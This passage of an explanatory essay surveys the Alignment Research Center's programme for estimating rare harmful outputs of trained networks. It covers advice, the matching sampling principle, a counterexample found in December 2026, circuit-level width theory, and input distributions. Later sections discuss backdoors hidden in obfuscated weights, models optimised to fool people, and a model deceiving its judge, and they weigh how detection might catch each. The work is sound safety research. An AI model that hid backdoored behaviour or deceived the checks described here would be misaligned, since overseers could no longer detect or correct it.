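where a is the list of activations entering the layer and g the list of error signals leaving it. This change has n² entries, but only 2n numbers determine it. After 100 such steps on a layer of width 10,000, the trained matrix is the initial random matrix plus a structured part that two million numbers describe completely. The matrix itself has 100 million entries. Anyone who recorded the updates has the structured part already.

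Such estimates are harder to extend to real training for two reasons. First, the updates depend on the initial weights, so the random part is no longer independent of the structured part. This dependence also complicates the equations for deep feature-learning limits. Second, with a million tokens per step, each update is a sum of a million such terms, but the matrix has only 10,000 rows, so this trick cannot compress the update.

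The Alignment Research Center's version of the idea is to find a structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. Advice would describe that distribution, and an algorithm would revise the advice slightly at each gradient step. The Center compares this to proof by induction, where its results on random networks are part of the base case and each revision would be the inductive step.

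Nobody knows yet what form such a description should take. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from June 2026, discusses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines all of AlphaZero's weights. This description is very compressed, but using it means repeating the training. Useful advice might therefore consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last and quicker to run. The researcher calls these thoughts half-baked, says that the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and would consider continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag".

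### The matching sampling principle

Behind this work is the matching sampling principle, which implies that good enough advice always exists. The Alignment Research Center stated it in full in 2025. Let M be an architecture with weights θ that takes two random strings of bits, c and x. The task is to estimate the average of M_θ(c, x) over x when c is given. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every choice of weights θ, there is some advice π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with which G does the following for every ε > 0:

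1. It takes no more time than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
2. Its error satisfies

$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

3. It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the error of an average over 1/ε² random samples. The string c prevents the advice from simply containing the answer.

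"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, it means that an estimate can't rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose an estimator starts from an estimate of 0, runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further advice may count only those 100 outputs, which gives 100/2ⁿ. It can use random numbers to choose which inputs to examine, but it can't generalise from the results without a reason.

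An example shows why an estimator given advice might be expected to keep up with sampling. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A rough calculation gives an estimate that it returns 1 half the time, but 10,000 samples show that the true figure is about 49%. A difference that large must have a cause. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit returns 1 on 49% of their 1,024 patterns. If the advice states that the other 90 bits don't matter, the estimator can run the circuit once on each of the 1,024 patterns and get the exact answer with fewer runs than the 10,000 used for sampling.

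Developers can use the advice only if they can find it. A second version of the principle therefore posits, for any training algorithm, an explaining algorithm that tracks training and produces the advice, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the constant were 1, training and explaining together would take twice as long as training alone. The error in this version is also averaged over the random seeds used in training, so an individual run could still be an exception.

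Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for rare harm. If an event has probability one in a billion and the budget is a million runs, the inequality allows a squared error of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, so it passes. The application to safety depends on the Center's expectation that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured ones, such as trained models.

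### Progress with learned weights

Most of the solved cases contain no learned weights. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on several problems about random objects, such as finding the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. The random multilayer perceptrons of the previous section are another such case. None of these problems needs advice, because there is no training to explain.

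The Center's first serious attempt to handle learned weights used a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights stays random and only the output weights are trained. Cumulant propagation is unreliable even in this case, because training can produce output weights for which the largest cumulants are of high order. The researchers instead write the sum entering the final neuron as a polynomial in the inputs. An exact formula then gives the sum's cumulants as an infinite series built from the polynomial's coefficients.

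The remaining tasks are to find the coefficients and sum the series. The coefficients can be supplied as advice if the hidden layer is wide enough that the network has many more weights than coefficients. With 10 inputs, for instance, there are 1,111 coefficients up to third order, compared with 10,000 output weights. The researchers believe an algorithm could learn the coefficients alongside gradient descent. Brute force is enough to sum the series when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For layers that are merely large, the researchers had made substantial progress by late 2025 but had no complete solution. It is also unclear whether the finished algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice.

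In this network the hidden features never change, so it avoids the main difficulty of feature learning. Fully trained models are hard to understand even when they are tiny. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of small networks that learned simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the Center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another, with 432 parameters, but failed.

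### The counterexample of December 2026

Because "mechanistic" has no definition, nobody can prove the matching sampling principle or ask a computer to search for estimators that satisfy it. The Center hoped to replace the word with something measurable, and proposed a stronger conjecture for the purpose. If one adds up the squared errors of a sampling estimate after one sample, two samples, three samples and so on, the total is proportional to

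$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\cdots,$$

which grows without limit. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite. Its error would have to fall slightly faster than that of sampling, by roughly a logarithmic factor.

Hilton and colleagues found estimators that achieve this for several problems, including random logical formulas. They were about to publish after about six months of work when the OpenAI model produced its counterexample. They checked it in the proof assistant Lean and concluded that it exposes a real obstacle, not a loophole in the conjecture's wording. The counterexample strictly disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator queries a random function. Extending it to ordinary computing time may require an unproved assumption from complexity theory, so they call the main conjecture "very likely false".

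The counterexample rules out a guarantee of beating sampling by a small factor, but a mechanistic estimator might still always match sampling, which is all that the matching sampling principle asserts. Hilton and colleagues therefore count it as only a small setback for the principle, but a larger one for the hope of a simple formal substitute. That substitute was already flawed, since quasi-Monte Carlo often achieves the same gain without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues are committed to the research programme, but their distinction between beating and matching sampling is sound. The principle is still a conjecture without a precise statement, and the most promising way of making it precise has now failed.

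### Simple circuits inside a large network

Width theory might also apply to trained models one circuit at a time. A theorist who helped prove the learnability theorem for mean-field networks conjectures that a large network breaks up into many small circuits, each simple enough that the network's width is effectively infinite for it. A language model might have one circuit that continues repeated phrases and another that counts forward through the days of the week. Each task takes only a modest amount of data to learn. If the network's width is much larger than that amount, the infinite-width limit should describe the circuit well, even though it describes the whole model badly.

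In this picture, each neuron has a role, and the weight between two neurons is random with a distribution that depends on both roles. The number of roles depends on the task and the data, not on the width, so widening the network adds more neurons to each role. Neurons are independent only once their roles are fixed, so their independence is compatible with complicated computation.

The circuits must also share a limited total size of weights, so each one learns as though large weights were penalized more heavily than the engineer specified. According to the theorist, this could push a circuit into the mean-field regime even when the whole network's scaling would suggest a kernel limit. Some supporting evidence comes from modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Narrow trained networks and infinitely wide mean-field networks learn the same wave-based method for it.

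The theorist does not expect this account to be complete. Some systems mix kernel and mean-field behaviour in ways that require a theory to treat both together. The mathematics is cleanest for Bayesian learning, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent. Some circuits depend on only one neuron or a handful, and this specialisation is also a problem for finite-width corrections. Researchers have found such neurons in image classifiers.

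That last doubt matters most for rare harm. A circuit for a common task might well use thousands of neurons, but there is no reason to expect the same of a circuit that responds to a one-in-a-billion trigger. Harm can also come from how circuits combine, as with the ten signs and 45 pairs, and describing each circuit separately would miss it.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Most cryptographers believe that a program, including a neural network, can be disguised so that no efficient inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If so, no estimator that uses only the final weights can work on every network.

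The Alignment Research Center proposes running the explaining algorithm alongside training, so that it records each new structure as gradient descent builds it into the weights, before anything could obscure it. Hilton makes the same point about backdoors. An estimator may be unable to detect a backdoor unaided, but it could account for one identified in the advice.

This answer limits who can use the method. A developer can record its own training runs, but a company that downloads another firm's finished model can't recover that record. The estimator also depends on the advice being accurate. The principle doesn't require advice to be checkable, and the Center argues that checking is unnecessary when the explaining algorithm has its own guarantee of accuracy. An outside auditor would still have to verify that the developer ran that algorithm on the actual training run.

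### Inputs without a formula

The cumulant algorithm starts from inputs with a known Gaussian distribution. There is no formula for the distribution of prompts that people send to a chatbot, only a large collection of examples. The proposed solution is to assume a family of distributions, fit its parameters to the examples, and calculate the model's average output over the fitted distribution.

This approach learns about the inputs from samples, which seems to break the rule against sampling. In the June 2026 account, the researcher argues that the exception is justified because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature that way. On this argument, ordinary statistics are enough for the data even though the model's internals need careful analysis.

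Suppose the input is a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and harm occurs when the number exceeds 6. If the true mean is 0, the probability of harm is about one in a billion. A thousand samples would almost certainly contain no harmful case, but we could use them to estimate the mean to within about 0.03. Calculating the tail from the fitted Gaussian then gives the probability of harm to within about 20%.

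All of that accuracy depends on the assumption that the inputs are Gaussian. If one input in a million came from a different source and always caused harm, the true probability would be about 1,000 times the estimate, and the thousand samples would have a 0.1% chance of including such an input. The argument about nature also fails when users optimise prompts to break the model. According to the same account, the Center has spent very little time on this problem, although it now looks like a set of definite technical questions.

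### No agreed definition of harm

The fifth premise of the argument from width requires someone to specify the harmful event. Wu and Hilton show that a formal definition can cover more than single tokens. For example, "the model writes buggy code" can be defined as the event that GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, gives a reply ending in "yes". This definition is precise, but it measures how often GPT-4 reports bugs, which may differ from how often the code contains them. Angell and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their judge of harmful answers.

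The Center's pipeline needs a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs, or the states of the world they lead to, by how good they are. A judge of single answers is not enough. According to the June 2026 account, nobody has found a concise set of rules that captures morality. The approach it describes as most plausible is for the AI to help users according to their current preferences and defer on hard questions to what they would conclude later. Even then, the function has to distinguish an action that improves the user's life from one that only persuades the user that their life has improved.

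Mechanistic anomaly detection is a partial alternative that would not need a full definition. An estimator that captured why a model normally gets good scores might flag cases where a good score had a different cause. This could in principle catch a model that deceives its judge, but nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and the Center has mostly set it aside. The same researcher thinks the most neglected part of the Center's agenda is the question of what to align a model to, and expects that it will be years before anyone can test an answer with the Center's tools.
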